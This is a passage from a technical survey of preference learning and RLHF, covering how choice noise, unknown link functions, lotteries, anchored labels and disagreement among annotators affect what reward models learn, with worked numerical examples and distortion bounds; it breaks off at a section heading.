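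Economists can also measure strength of preference by asking a person what sum of money is worth as much to them as a lottery, and then check this valuation against the person's choices. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) models both responses as the same true value plus a random error, and lets the errors differ between the two methods.

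Suppose a lottery is worth 18 dollars to someone, and the alternative is 20 dollars for sure. If the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 4 dollars in choices and 2 dollars in valuations, this person takes the sure sum in 69 percent of choices but states a value below 20 dollars in 84 percent of valuations. The frequencies differ even though the preference is the same. If the errors are symmetric but their sizes are unknown, the model predicts only that both frequencies fall on the same side of 50 percent. Even this prediction can fail in a mixed group, where 70 percent of people could choose the safe option while only 30 percent give valuations that favour it, although every individual has stable preferences.

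Earlier researchers found that people choose the safer option more often than their valuations imply, and some concluded that people have no stable preferences to measure. O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalysed 323 experiments from that literature and 424 newer ones in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. Even under their strongest general assumptions about noise, they could statistically reject stable preferences in only 20 percent of the older experiments and 12 percent of the newer ones.

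The results changed when the analysis linked each person's choices to that person's own valuations and assumed normally distributed errors and preferences. It then rejected stable preferences in about 80 percent of 84 groupings of the newer data. Choices showed more risk aversion than valuations in about half the groupings and less in the other half. O'Donoghue and colleagues note that such a rejection may mean that the assumptions about noise are wrong, rather than that preferences are unstable.

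These findings are evidence against treating a choice frequency as a direct measure of strength of preference. The frequency also depends on how noisy the method of asking is, and O'Donoghue and colleagues estimate that choices would be noisier than valuations if preferences were stable. A person's choices often don't relate to their stated valuation as they would if both reflected one fixed value plus noise. Frequencies may still be informative, and a likelihood model could include a separate noise level for each method.

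### Estimating the link function

A middle course is to assume that frequencies reflect strength of preference without assuming the logistic curve. Kallus leaves the link function unknown but assumes that it is increasing and the same for every comparison. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because everything about the two options affects the choice through a single number.

Chains of comparisons make it possible to measure differences in utility even when the curve that relates them to choice frequencies is unknown. Suppose people choose A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time. Since the curve is the same for both pairs, the two differences are equal, and the difference between A and C is twice as large. If people choose A over C 90 percent of the time, then a 90 percent majority indicates twice the difference of a 70 percent majority, and the analyst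 can apply that to other pairs. A logistic curve would have predicted 84 percent. Kallus proves that such reasoning recovers the reward up to its unit, and up to a constant for each question, when there are at least three possible answers and the differences between them vary enough.

Kallus then develops three ways to train a language model without fixing the curve:

- **Fitting a rising curve.** For each candidate reward, the computer sorts the comparisons by predicted difference and finds the rising curve that best fits the choices. It keeps the reward with the highest likelihood. Kallus proves that this converges to the right policy but not how fast.
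- **Averaging similar comparisons.** The computer estimates the chance of choosing the first answer by averaging the choices in comparisons with similar predicted differences. If the reward class isn't too complex, the error shrinks almost as fast as n^(−1/2). A reward and its exact opposite score equally well, so the analyst must afterwards check which of them agrees with the choices.
- **Ranking comparisons against each other.** A good reward should predict a larger advantage for the first answer in comparisons where people chose it than in comparisons where they chose the second. The method counts how often this holds across all such pairs of comparisons.

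Besides a common curve, all three require that the class of models being trained contain the best policy, and that any two rewards that explain the choices equally well lead to the same policy.

Kallus tested the methods on simulated choices, using choice curves that became flatter in the middle. At the most extreme setting, people chose the better answer 51 percent of the time when the answers differed by 0.5, 56 percent when they differed by 1 and 94 percent when they differed by 2. Direct preference optimisation, which assumes a logistic curve, did well when that assumption was correct and worse as the true curve flattened. The ranking method also got worse, because the version that is practical to train uses a logistic penalty. Averaging similar comparisons gave the best results throughout.

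A second experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The three methods that didn't assume a particular curve again held up better when the logistic curve was wrong. Of these, the ranking method was the most stable. Kallus treats the results as qualitative because the experiment had only four repetitions.

In both experiments the computer generated every choice from a single curve, so the results show what the methods gain if the main assumption is true, but they don't show that people's choices follow such a curve. In the example with the long technical answer, a 66 percent majority indicated a larger difference than a 73 percent majority, which can't happen if all the choices follow a single rising curve.

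### Improving a policy using only signs

A system may not need to measure strength of preference if judges can keep telling it which of two policies is better. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) describes such a method for robots. At each step, the computer makes a small random change to the robot's policy and runs both versions. Judges compare the results several times. If most of them prefer the changed version, the computer moves the policy in that direction, and otherwise it moves the policy in the opposite direction, regardless of the size of the majority.

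The link function can be unknown, but it must rise smoothly, treat the two options symmetrically and have a positive slope at zero. Zhang and Ying prove that the method approaches a policy that small changes can't noticeably improve, though a very different policy might still be better. With N comparisons per step, the part of their error bound that comes from noisy votes shrinks as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many comparisons.

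In their experiments, the simulated judge followed either a logistic curve or a straight line cut off at zero and one. The table compares Sign-SZPO with ZPG, an earlier method by Zhang and Ying that assumes a logistic curve and uses it to estimate how much better one policy is than another. The figures are average final rewards over 50 runs.

| Simulated robot | True curve | ZPG | Sign-SZPO |
|---|---|---|---|
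| HalfCheetah | Logistic | 1,734 | 1,589 |
| HalfCheetah | Linear | 1,346 | 1,542 |
| Hopper | Logistic | 3,079 | 3,055 |
| Hopper | Linear | 2,831 | 3,006 |

ZPG did slightly better when its assumption was true and worse when it was false. Ignoring margins reduced performance only slightly in these tasks, but Zhang and Ying note that the simulated robots behave almost predictably. When results depend on chance, majority votes can favour the wrong policy.

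Suppose a safe policy always earns 1 and a risky one earns 2 with a probability of 60 percent and −10 otherwise. A judge who always picks the higher reward prefers the risky policy in 60 percent of comparisons, although it loses 2.8 on average. A less reliable judge, whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, does better and prefers the safe policy in 56 percent of comparisons, because this judge often overlooks the small gain but almost never the large loss. In this case, the choice frequencies contain the information about strength of preference that the system needs.

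Zhang and Ying's solution is to have judges compare the average results of large batches of runs, which reduces the effect of chance. They acknowledge that people may not be able to average a large batch accurately. The computer's calculation doesn't use the strength of preferences, but the method then depends on the judges to weigh large losses against small gains.

### Choices between lotteries

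Analysts can also learn how much people value things from choices that involve known risks, without relying on how inconsistent those choices are. The standard approach assumes that a person maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes' utilities. Economists call utilities inferred this way von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

In the earlier example, three films have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 in one case and 0, 1 and 50 in the other. The person could be offered a choice between the second film for certain and a lottery that gives the third film with probability q and the first film otherwise. They would switch to the lottery when q passes 50 percent in the first case and 2 percent in the second. The switching point gives the ratio of the utility differences.

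Under Manski's assumption, an analyst could find that point by counting wrong predictions, because expected utility is a weighted sum in which the probabilities are the features and the utilities are the weights.

Chen and Liu use maximum likelihood instead. They estimate a person's utility for money together with the size of their errors, which are assumed to follow a Gumbel distribution. They set the utility of nothing to 0 and of the largest sum to 1, and require the utility curve to rise, to get no steeper as the sum grows, and to stay below a maximum slope. The estimation problem then has no false optima, and the requirements help when there are few choices to learn from. In tests with a simulated investor, adding them gave better results than using the choices alone. A curve that never gets steeper rules out risk-seeking, so the method would misdescribe someone who seeks risk.

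Utilities learned from lotteries also mix how much a person likes each outcome with how they feel about risk. Someone who takes the second film over a 50-50 chance of the first or third may think the second is nearly as good as the third, or may simply dislike gambling. The distinction may not matter for a system that has to choose between risky actions on the person's behalf, but it matters if the aim is to measure how much the person enjoys each film. Measured risk aversion also depends on the form of the question. In the groupings that O'Donoghue and colleagues analysed, choices tended to show more aversion to risk than valuations when a sure sum was set against a lottery with two outcomes, but less when the lottery had three.

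### Comparisons with fixed anchors

Asking judges to compare each option with a fixed standard also gives information about strength. Fang and colleagues add two labels to each answer, which record whether its utility passes a lower threshold and whether it passes a higher one. These could correspond to "acceptable" and "good". Call the thresholds t1 and t2, and let z1 and z2 be the points on the standard normal curve that match the shares of judgements that pass them. If utilities are normally distributed, then

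s = (t2 − t1)/(z1 − z2) and r = t1 + s z1,

where r is the answer's mean utility and s its standard deviation. Two shares determine two unknowns.

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. One answer is acceptable in 84 percent of judgements and good in 50 percent, so z1 is 1, z2 is 0, and both r and s are 1. Another is acceptable in 69 percent and good in 50 percent, so its mean is also 1, but its standard deviation is 2. If judges compare each of them with a third answer, which has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, they prefer the third answer to the first 76 percent of the time and to the second only 67 percent. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons would give the second answer a higher score than the first, although their means are equal.

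The thresholds set the zero point and the unit, which comparisons alone don't determine. If the same thresholds apply to every question, answers to different questions can also be compared. Fang and colleagues report that their method improved both reward models and the language models trained with them on four datasets where judges often disagree.

However, existing datasets rarely include such labels, so Fang and colleagues created them by scoring each answer with other reward models and with language models acting as judges, then placing the thresholds at chosen percentiles of the scores. The information about strength therefore came from those models, not from the people who made the comparisons. The proof requires the labels and the comparisons to reflect the same underlying utility. Human labels would meet that requirement more directly, but only if "good" meant the same for every judge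 and every question. If judges apply a stricter standard to medical questions than to film reviews, the formula will underestimate the value of the medical answers relative to the reviews.

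## What each objective learns when people disagree

Most preference datasets pool choices from many people without recording who made which choice. If those people want different things, no single utility function describes them all, and any fitted function is a compromise. Researchers usually judge the compromise by whether it ranks options in order of their average utility across people.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) base this standard on the fact that choices don't fully determine utilities. Adding 10 to all of one person's utilities changes none of that person's choices, so it shouldn't change the group's ranking either. Ranking options by average utility passes this test, because every option's average rises by the same amount. Ranking each option by the utility of the person who likes it least fails, because the extra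 10 can change who that person is, and therefore the ranking. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's utilities pass, and the average is the case with equal weights.

An average also needs a common unit. The models in this section mostly use the noise in people's choices as that unit, so a person who answers more consistently counts as caring more. But that person may just be more careful, and comparisons can't distinguish caring more from being more careful.

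### Ranking by share of wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people disagree, a Bradley-Terry model fit by maximum likelihood ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. This holds if every option has its own utility and all pairs come up equally often.

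The proof follows from the matching condition for maximum likelihood, under which each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Write û(a) for the fitted utility of option a and σ for the logistic curve. If we add one half to both sides, for an imaginary comparison of a with itself, the condition becomes

Σ σ(û(a) − û(c)) = wins of a + ½,

where the sum runs over all options c, including a. The left side is the same increasing function of û(a) for every option, so an option with more wins must have a higher fitted utility.

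Suppose 60 percent of people rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A, and everyone always chooses the answer they prefer. A wins 60 percent of the time against both B and C. B wins 40 percent of the time against A and always beats C, for an average of 70 percent. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood therefore ranks B first, with a score 0.31 higher than A's, and predicts that A beats B 42 percent of the time, when the true figure is 60 percent. Minimizing the number of wrong predictions ranks A first, because most people prefer A to either alternative.

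Which ranking is better depends on utilities that the choices don't reveal. The table gives two possibilities.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1:** utility for the 60 percent | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Utility for the 40 percent | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Average | 6 | 9.4 | 2 |
| **Case 2:** utility for the 60 percent | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for the 40 percent | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

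Maximum likelihood picks the best answer in case 1, and the error count picks it in case 2. Each person makes the same choices in both cases, so no method that uses only the comparisons can be right in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general. In case 2, as in Xing's example of uneven attention, maximum likelihood gives the wrong result even though the majority is right about every pair.

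They also describe a case where maximum likelihood does recover the order of the averages. In it, each person's utility for an option is that option's average plus a deviation, and the deviations are independent across options and have the same spread for every option. These assumptions are natural for noise but describe taste poorly, since someone who likes one long technical answer more than average will probably like the next one more too.

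An option's Borda count is the average, over people, of its percentile in each person's own ranking, so strong feelings count for little. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This spares the majority a small inconvenience but may deprive a few students of their chance to afford college. The researchers also warn that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so giving extreme utilities less weight isn't always a fault.

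Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60 percent who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's average share of wins would fall from 70 to 40 percent and C's would rise to 50. A would then come first with 60 percent. Under the error count, they would gain nothing by lying because A already comes first.

### Why maximum likelihood gives firm preferences less weight

The Borda result applies when each option has its own utility. Aouad and colleagues derive a related result for utilities that are weighted sums of features. Each person has their own list of weights θ, and the aim is to recover the average list, or at least its direction. Let d be the feature differences in a comparison and θ̂ the weights that maximise the likelihood. The matching condition is

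E[σ(θ̂·d) d] = E[σ(θ·d) d],

where the right side averages over people as well as pairs.

If d is normally distributed with mean zero, a result called Stein's lemma turns each side into an average slope, and the condition becomes

θ̂ is proportional to E[w(θ) θ], where w(θ) = E[σ(θ·d)(1 − σ(θ·d))].

The factor w(θ) is the average variance of a person's choices. It is largest for people whose choices are close to 50/50 and smallest for people who nearly always answer the same way. Maximum likelihood therefore recovers a weighted average in which firm preferences get less weight.

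For example, suppose half the judges care only about brevity, with a weight of 1, and the other half only about accuracy, with a weight of 10. In the true average, accuracy matters ten times as much as brevity. If both features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, w is 0.207 for the first half and 0.039 for the second. The fitted weights are proportional to 0.207 for brevity and 0.39 for accuracy, so accuracy appears to matter only 1.9 times as much.

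Aouad and colleagues conclude that the people with the firmest preferences are ignored in the limit, but their formula implies that these people keep some influence, though it is capped. As a person's weights grow, w(θ) shrinks in inverse proportion, so the product w(θ)θ doesn't vanish. In the example, raising the weight on accuracy from 10 to 1,000 would barely change the fit, because the contribution of those judges levels off at about 0.40.

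### When counting errors recovers the average

Aouad and colleagues propose minimizing the number of wrong predictions instead of maximizing the likelihood, and call this method the Sign estimator. They assume that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for every group that likes an option more than average by some amount, an equally large group likes it less by the same amount. The normal distributions that economists commonly use to model varied tastes satisfy this assumption.

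Let t be the average utility of A minus that of B, and let a particular person's difference be t + v, where v has the same distribution as −v. Across the population, the probability of choosing A is

g(t) = E[σ(t + v)].

When t is zero, g is one half, because σ(v) and σ(−v) add up to 1 and v and −v are equally likely. Since σ is increasing, g rises with t, so most choices go to A exactly when A has the higher average utility. This is Manski's better-than-half condition, with average utility in place of one person's utility. By the earlier argument for maximum score, average utility then has the lowest expected error count, and any other utility that does as well must order the compared pairs the same way.

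The judges of brevity and accuracy show how the methods differ. Two equal groups are always symmetric around their average, because they lie the same distance from it in opposite directions. Most choices therefore go to the first answer exactly when its brevity advantage plus ten times its accuracy advantage is positive. Minimising wrong predictions recovers the accuracy-to-brevity ratio of 10, which maximum likelihood reduced to 1.9.

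The paper's general version of the assumption is slightly too weak for the proof. It requires people's deviations from the average to be symmetric for each option separately, while the proof needs the difference between two options' deviations to be symmetric. Suppose three equal groups have deviations of −1, 0 and 1 for A, and 0, 1 and −1 for B. Each list is symmetric, but the differences (A minus B) are −1, −1 and 2. If A's average utility is higher by 0.1, the groups still choose B 51 percent of the time. For weighted sums of features, Aouad and colleagues require the whole list of weights to be symmetric around its average, which guarantees symmetric differences.

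They also bound the error for n comparisons and q features. With probability at least 1 − 2η, and once n is large enough, the angle between the estimated and true average weights is at most

C ((q − 1 + log(log(n)/η))/n)^(1/3) + √(log(log(n)/η)/n),

where C doesn't depend on n. This is the cube-root rate of other maximum score estimates. It compares well with methods that try to estimate the whole distribution of tastes, whose rates get rapidly worse as features are added. The bound requires bounded feature differences, some pairs that are nearly identical, and a minimum share of people whose weights are close to the average in every direction. The brevity and accuracy example fails the last condition, since nobody there is near the average. The estimate still converges in that case, but the bound doesn't guarantee how fast.

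### A test with simulated people

To test the method, Aouad and colleagues needed people whose utilities they knew, so they simulated them with a language model. They took 200 personas from a collection of "digital twins", each a summary of one real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. They chose half to cover the variety in the collection and half at random. For 43,834 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, they gave GPT-4o-mini each persona's summary and recorded the probability that it would prefer the first answer.

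They then fitted a list of 2,880 weights to each persona's probabilities, using features from another language model, gpt-oss-20b. The average of the 200 lists served as the true average utility. They drew simulated choices from the personas and gave each method these choices without the personas' names.

With 200,000 choices, the standard RLHF fit was off by 63 degrees and the Sign estimator by 41. The researchers report that the standard fit picked a different answer from the true average about 12 or 13 percent of the time, and the Sign estimator about 8 percent. They then repeated the test after exaggerating the differences between personas.

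| Variance between personas | Angle, likelihood | Angle, error count | Disagreement, likelihood | Disagreement, error count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63° | 42° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 4 times | 66° | 43° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 8 times | 71° | 47° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 12 times | 74° | 50° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

The error count did better in every row, even though the researchers hadn't made the personas symmetric. The table is weaker evidence for their explanation. Multiplying the variance by twelve added only 11 degrees to the likelihood fit's error, and a straight line through the four figures would put the error at about 62 degrees with no disagreement. If everyone agreed, maximum likelihood would have the right model, and any remaining error would come from having to estimate 2,880 weights. Much of the gap between the methods may therefore have little to do with disagreement. A run with 200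 identical personas would settle the question.

The angles also overstate how many pairs are reversed. If answers differed equally in all directions, an error of 41 degrees would reverse 23 percent of pairs, but the Sign estimator reversed only 8 percent, probably because real answers differ mostly along directions that the fit gets right.

Aouad and colleagues also compared the Sign estimator with an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm that uses information about who made each choice. The algorithm sorts people into a few groups, fits a Bradley-Terry model to each group, moves each person to the group whose model best explains their choices, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle. With two groups it beat the standard fit, but it got worse with three or five, and the Sign estimator beat it in all three cases. Each simulated person had made only five choices, which gave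 the algorithm little information for sorting them.

In all these tests, a language model estimated what 200 personas would prefer, and those estimates served as the ground truth. On a typical question, two personas' probabilities differed by about 10 percentage points. Real people may disagree more than that, and less symmetrically.

### When a minority has much more to lose

Symmetry fails when a few people have much more at stake than the rest. Suppose 70 percent of people gain 1 from a new option and 30 percent lose 10. The average utility is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, so by this standard the option is clearly bad. If everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model, the share of choices in its favour is

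0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−10) = 0.512.

Maximum likelihood gives the option a utility of 0.05 and the error count ranks it above the alternative, so both methods favour it. Raising the loss from 10 to 1,000 would change almost nothing, because the 30 percent already refuse practically every time.

Aouad and colleagues use an example of this kind to criticise RLHF, but their own estimator makes the same mistake. With only two options, both methods favour whichever wins more than half the choices, so changing the objective can't help. The deviations from the average are far from symmetric, at 3.3 for the majority and −7.7 for the minority. The Pell Grant example is asymmetric in the same way but with the signs reversed, since a few students gain a great deal from information that most users find slightly annoying.

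Both methods would reject the option if slightly fewer people liked it. People who like it accept it only 73 percent of the time, so they must make up at least 68 percent of the population for most answers to favor it. When people answer less reliably on questions they care little about, a small majority can lose to a minority with firm views. Bradley-Terry noise therefore gives strength of feeling some influence, but with a loss of 10 that influence is much smaller than the average requires.

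### How much utility a method can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how bad such mistakes can get. They assume that each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers A to B with probability σ(k(u(A) − u(B))), where k measures how reliably choices follow utility. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data, so a distortion of 1 is perfect.

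They prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (k/2)(1 + e^(−k))/(1 − e^(−k)).

If people pick an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1 percent of the time, k is 4.6 and D is about 2.3.

The proof uses a population in which every comparison is a tie. In a version with k = 4.6, about 19 percent of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The minority chooses the special answer over any other 99 percent of the time and the majority does so 39 percent of the time, so overall it is chosen exactly 50 percent of the time. The other answers also tie with each other. The data therefore don't distinguish the special answer, even though its average utility is 0.19 and that of the others is 0.08. A method can only guess which answer is best, and with many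 answers it will almost always guess wrong.

This result is stronger than the earlier impossibility theorem, which assumed that people always choose what they prefer. Here the choices are noisy in exactly the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and the analyst knows k. With unlimited answers from each person, the analyst could recover that person's utilities up to a constant, but one answer each from an unlimited number of people is not enough.

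One method achieves the lower bound. Nash learning from human feedback chooses a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats more than half the time. The proof that its distortion is at most D replaces the logistic curve with a straight-line bound. For any utilities between 0 and 1,

σ(k(u(A) − u(B))) − ½ ≤ k(L u(A) − l u(B)),

where L = 1/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at zero and l = (σ(k) − ½)/k is its average slope between 0 and k. Let A be an answer drawn from the Nash mixture and B one drawn from the best possible mixture. The Nash mixture wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero on average. L times its average utility is then at least l times the best average utility, and L/l equals D.

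The same argument applies to the error count when one answer beats each of the others in more than half of their comparisons. The ranking with the fewest errors then puts that answer first, so choosing it loses at most a factor of D. The argument fails when majority preferences form a cycle, because the top-ranked answer may then lose to another answer in most of their comparisons.

Maximum likelihood has a weaker guarantee. Gölz and colleagues show that if a system picks the answer with the highest fitted reward, the distortion is at most D², or about 5.5 when k is 4.6. For large k, the worst-case distortion is at least roughly k, which is twice the optimal value. These bounds describe the worst case, so they don't measure how much utility a typical RLHF system loses.

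### How the choice of comparisons changes the ranking

The guarantee for RLHF no longer holds when the language model has to stay close to a reference model, as it does in practice. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow exponentially with k. If the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit.

Their proof depends on which answers people compare. In a version with k = 5, a 3 percent minority values answer B at 1 and answers A and C at 0. The other 97 percent value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. A's average utility is 0.19 and B's is 0.03, and people prefer A to B 71 percent of the time. But B wins 3.6 percent of its comparisons with C, while A wins only 3.2 percent.

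If A and B are compared with each other less than about 1 percent as often as each is compared with C, the likelihood fit wrongly ranks B above A, because nearly all its information about them comes from the comparisons with C. The error doesn't matter if the system can give answer C, but if the reference model almost never produces C, the system must choose between A and B, and it chooses B. Counting wrong predictions ranks all three correctly, however small the share of direct comparisons between A and B, as long as there are enough to show which answer the majority prefers.

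Shirali and colleagues give an example in which a tiny change in sampling is enough. Two equally large groups value three answers as follows.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The second answer is best on average. If the first two answers are sampled equally often, maximum likelihood ranks the second highest when the third makes up 2 percent of the answers sampled for comparison, but ranks the first highest when the third makes up 4 percent. More data doesn't help, since both results already assume unlimited data. The error count is right in both cases, because two equal groups are symmetric and 50.2 percent of choices favour the second answer over the first. But that majority is so narrow that it would take more than 150,000 direct comparisons to be 95 percent confident of the result.

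Copies of an answer have a similar effect. In the example where 60 percent rank the answers A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A, maximum likelihood put B first. Suppose the dataset instead contains four nearly identical versions of B, and people choose between any two of them at random. A's average share of wins stays at 60 percent, but each version of B now wins only 58 percent, because a smaller share of its comparisons are against C. Maximum likelihood now puts A first, although nobody's opinion has changed. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) addresses this problem. The analyst could restore the original ranking in the example by giving each version of B a quarter of the weight, but would have to know which answers are copies.

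Sampling can still affect which ranking minimizes the error count. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, every ranking gets at least one pair wrong, and which wrong pair adds the fewest errors depends on how often each pair appears in the data. The same is true when the reward class is too limited to match every majority.

Shirali and colleagues also found sensitivity to sampling in survey data. A Pew Research Center survey asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each of the four answers. Borda count ranked the third answer first, although it was no group's favourite, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. Moderately changing how often each answer came up for comparison changed Borda count's winner. The survey didn't ask people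 to compare the answers, so these utilities depend on the researchers' model.

Public rankings of AI systems may have the same weakness. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena fits a single Bradley-Terry model to votes from people with very different tasks, and shows new and highly ranked models more often. The top model could in theory be much less useful to the average visitor than one ranked below it, though Gölz and colleagues don't show that this has happened.

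### Modelling types of people

A mixture model estimates the disagreement instead of averaging over it. It assumes that the population consists of a few types, each with its own utilities, and estimates both the utilities and the size of each type. Anonymous single comparisons aren't enough for this, as the population in which every comparison ties shows. The model needs several choices from each person, labeled as coming from the same person.

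The 70/30 example shows what the extra answers add. Suppose each person considers the same option three times and their errors are independent.

| Result | If everyone were alike | With the two types |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts once out of one | 51% | 51% |
| Accepts twice out of two | 26% | 37% |
| Accepts three times out of three | 13% | 27% |

The two columns match on single answers but differ on repeated ones. A model with two types has three unknowns (the size of one type and the two acceptance rates), which the three frequencies are enough to determine. The analyst would find that 70 percent of people accept 73 percent of the time and the rest almost never accept. To conclude that the option is bad on average, the analyst only needs to show that the minority accepts less than about 9 percent of the time, which implies a loss greater than 2.3.

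This depends on the logistic curve even more than an ordinary fit does, because the curve converts the minority's acceptance rate into the size of its loss. People may also remember their previous answer and repeat it, which would make them look more certain than they are. Asking different questions avoids this, but then the analyst needs a model that connects the questions.

Shirali and colleagues study how much information about annotators direct preference optimisation and similar methods need. If each comparison comes with another by the same person, these methods can correct part of the error that disagreement causes. If every type of person judges every pair, they can recover the policy that is best on average. But the method that Shirali and colleagues propose for this case uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that no direct method can use the remaining pairs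 and still be sure of finding that policy. To use all the data, developers would have to train a separate reward model for each type, which costs more.

Siththaranjan and colleagues try to account for disagreement without knowing who made each choice. Their method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on Anthropic's data, in which some judges chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of judgement scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests. One version of the new method reduced this to 13 percent when each answer was scored by the low end of its estimated range, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

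The method also detected the disagreement. In the version that assumes normally distributed utilities, differences between the answers explained 89 percent of the variation in utility with helpfulness judgements alone, 77 percent with harmlessness judgements alone and 53 percent with both together. But the impossibility results still apply to the method, which treats the utilities of the two answers in a pair as independent draws even though the same judge, with the same aims, evaluates both. The low scores are useful as warnings that people may disagree about an answer, but they are not reliable estimates of how much anyone would lose.

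A chatbot that knows something about its users can also give different people different answers. If half the users assign value 1 to answer A and 0 to everything else, and the other half do the same for answer B, any fixed policy that chooses between A and B achieves an average value of one half, while a system that can tell the groups apart achieves 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to this setting. The developer lists the groups in advance, and the system must have access to each user's group memberships. The groups may overlap. With one comparison per user, the method eventually achieves the distortion bound D within every group at once, measured against the best single policy for that group.

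The method needs more data overall when a group is small, because the error depends on how many of the sampled users belong to that group. Adding more groups to the list requires little extra data. Within a group whose members nearly all share a favourite answer, the distortion approaches 1 if the system is free to give that answer. Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

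But grouping users helps only if the groups differ in their preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if the visible information about users is unrelated to their preferences, no method can improve on D. In the 70/30 example, a developer who could see who belonged to the 30 percent could offer the option only to the others. If the developer instead grouped users by age, and age were unrelated to who gained or lost, each group would have the same 70/30 split and a majority in each would still favour the option.

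## Whether the learned ranking respects unanimous and majority preferences

Developers can't give every answer its own utility, because a chatbot can produce endlessly many answers and people compare only a few of them. So they choose a limited reward class, such as weighted sums of features, and use it to score the rest. Changing one answer's utility then also changes others, so fitting one comparison better can mean fitting another worse. Maximum likelihood and the error count make this trade-off differently, and either can rank two answers contrary to the preference of most people, or even of everyone.

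### From one pair to several

With a single pair and no limit on the utilities, maximum likelihood and the error count both rank the majority's choice higher. Maximum likelihood does so because it sets the utility difference to the logarithm of the odds, which is positive for the majority's choice. Statisticians call ranking the majority's choice higher in this way classification calibration. Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe showed in 2006 that a convex penalty has this property exactly when its slope is well defined at a tie and it falls as the prediction moves towards the right answer. An, Nakshbandi and Du stress in *Differential Voting* (2026) that the property concerns one pair and doesn't determine how a method ranks many options at once.

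The agreement can end when two kinds of comparison share a weight. Suppose answers differ only in length, and an answer's utility is θ times its length in hundreds of words. In ten comparisons, the answers differ by 100 words, and people choose the longer one six times. In three others, the answers differ by 400 words, and people choose the longer one once. If θ is positive, the model always predicts the longer answer and gets 4 + 2 = 6 choices wrong. If θ is negative, it gets 6 + 1 = 7 wrong. Minimising wrong predictions therefore ranks longer answers higher.

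Maximum likelihood favours shorter ones. With σ for the logistic curve, its matching condition is

6 + 4 × 1 = 10σ(θ) + 4 × 3σ(4θ).

The left side is 10 and the right side is 11 at θ = 0, so θ must be negative. The solution is about −0.07. Each of the three long comparisons counts four times as much as a short one, so together they outweigh the six-to-four result among the short ones. Repeating the same 13 choices a thousand times would not change either method's answer.

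The extra weight would be justified if the logistic model were correct, because a pair that differs by 400 words gives more information about θ than one that differs by 100. But these choices suggest that people like slightly longer answers and dislike much longer ones, and no single θ can represent both preferences. If each kind of pair had its own utility difference, both methods would follow the majority in each and make five errors.

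### Two standards for a ranking

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences, offers standards for judging such rankings. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, adapt them to limited reward classes. In their model, each person ranks the options by their own weighted sum of features and never makes mistakes. The learning method sees everyone's ranking and must return a feasible one, meaning a ranking that some weighted sum can produce. They concentrate on two standards, or axioms:

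- **Pareto optimality.** If everyone prefers one option to another, the learned ranking must do the same.
- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If a feasible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the method must return that ranking.

The second axiom applies only when a feasible ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of options. Majority preferences can form a cycle, and even when they don't, the ranking they produce may not be feasible. Ge and colleagues give an example with three people who have different favourites but the same second choice, which beats every other option by at least two votes to one. No linear reward can rank it first, because its features lie between those of the other options and a weighted sum of features is always highest at an extreme.

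When every option has its own utility, maximum likelihood ranks options by Borda count and therefore satisfies Pareto optimality. If everyone prefers A to B, then A beats any third option at least as often as B does, and also beats B, so A has the higher Borda count. But maximum likelihood can violate majority consistency even in this setting, as in the earlier example where it ranked B first although 60 percent of people preferred A.

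### How maximum likelihood reverses a unanimous preference

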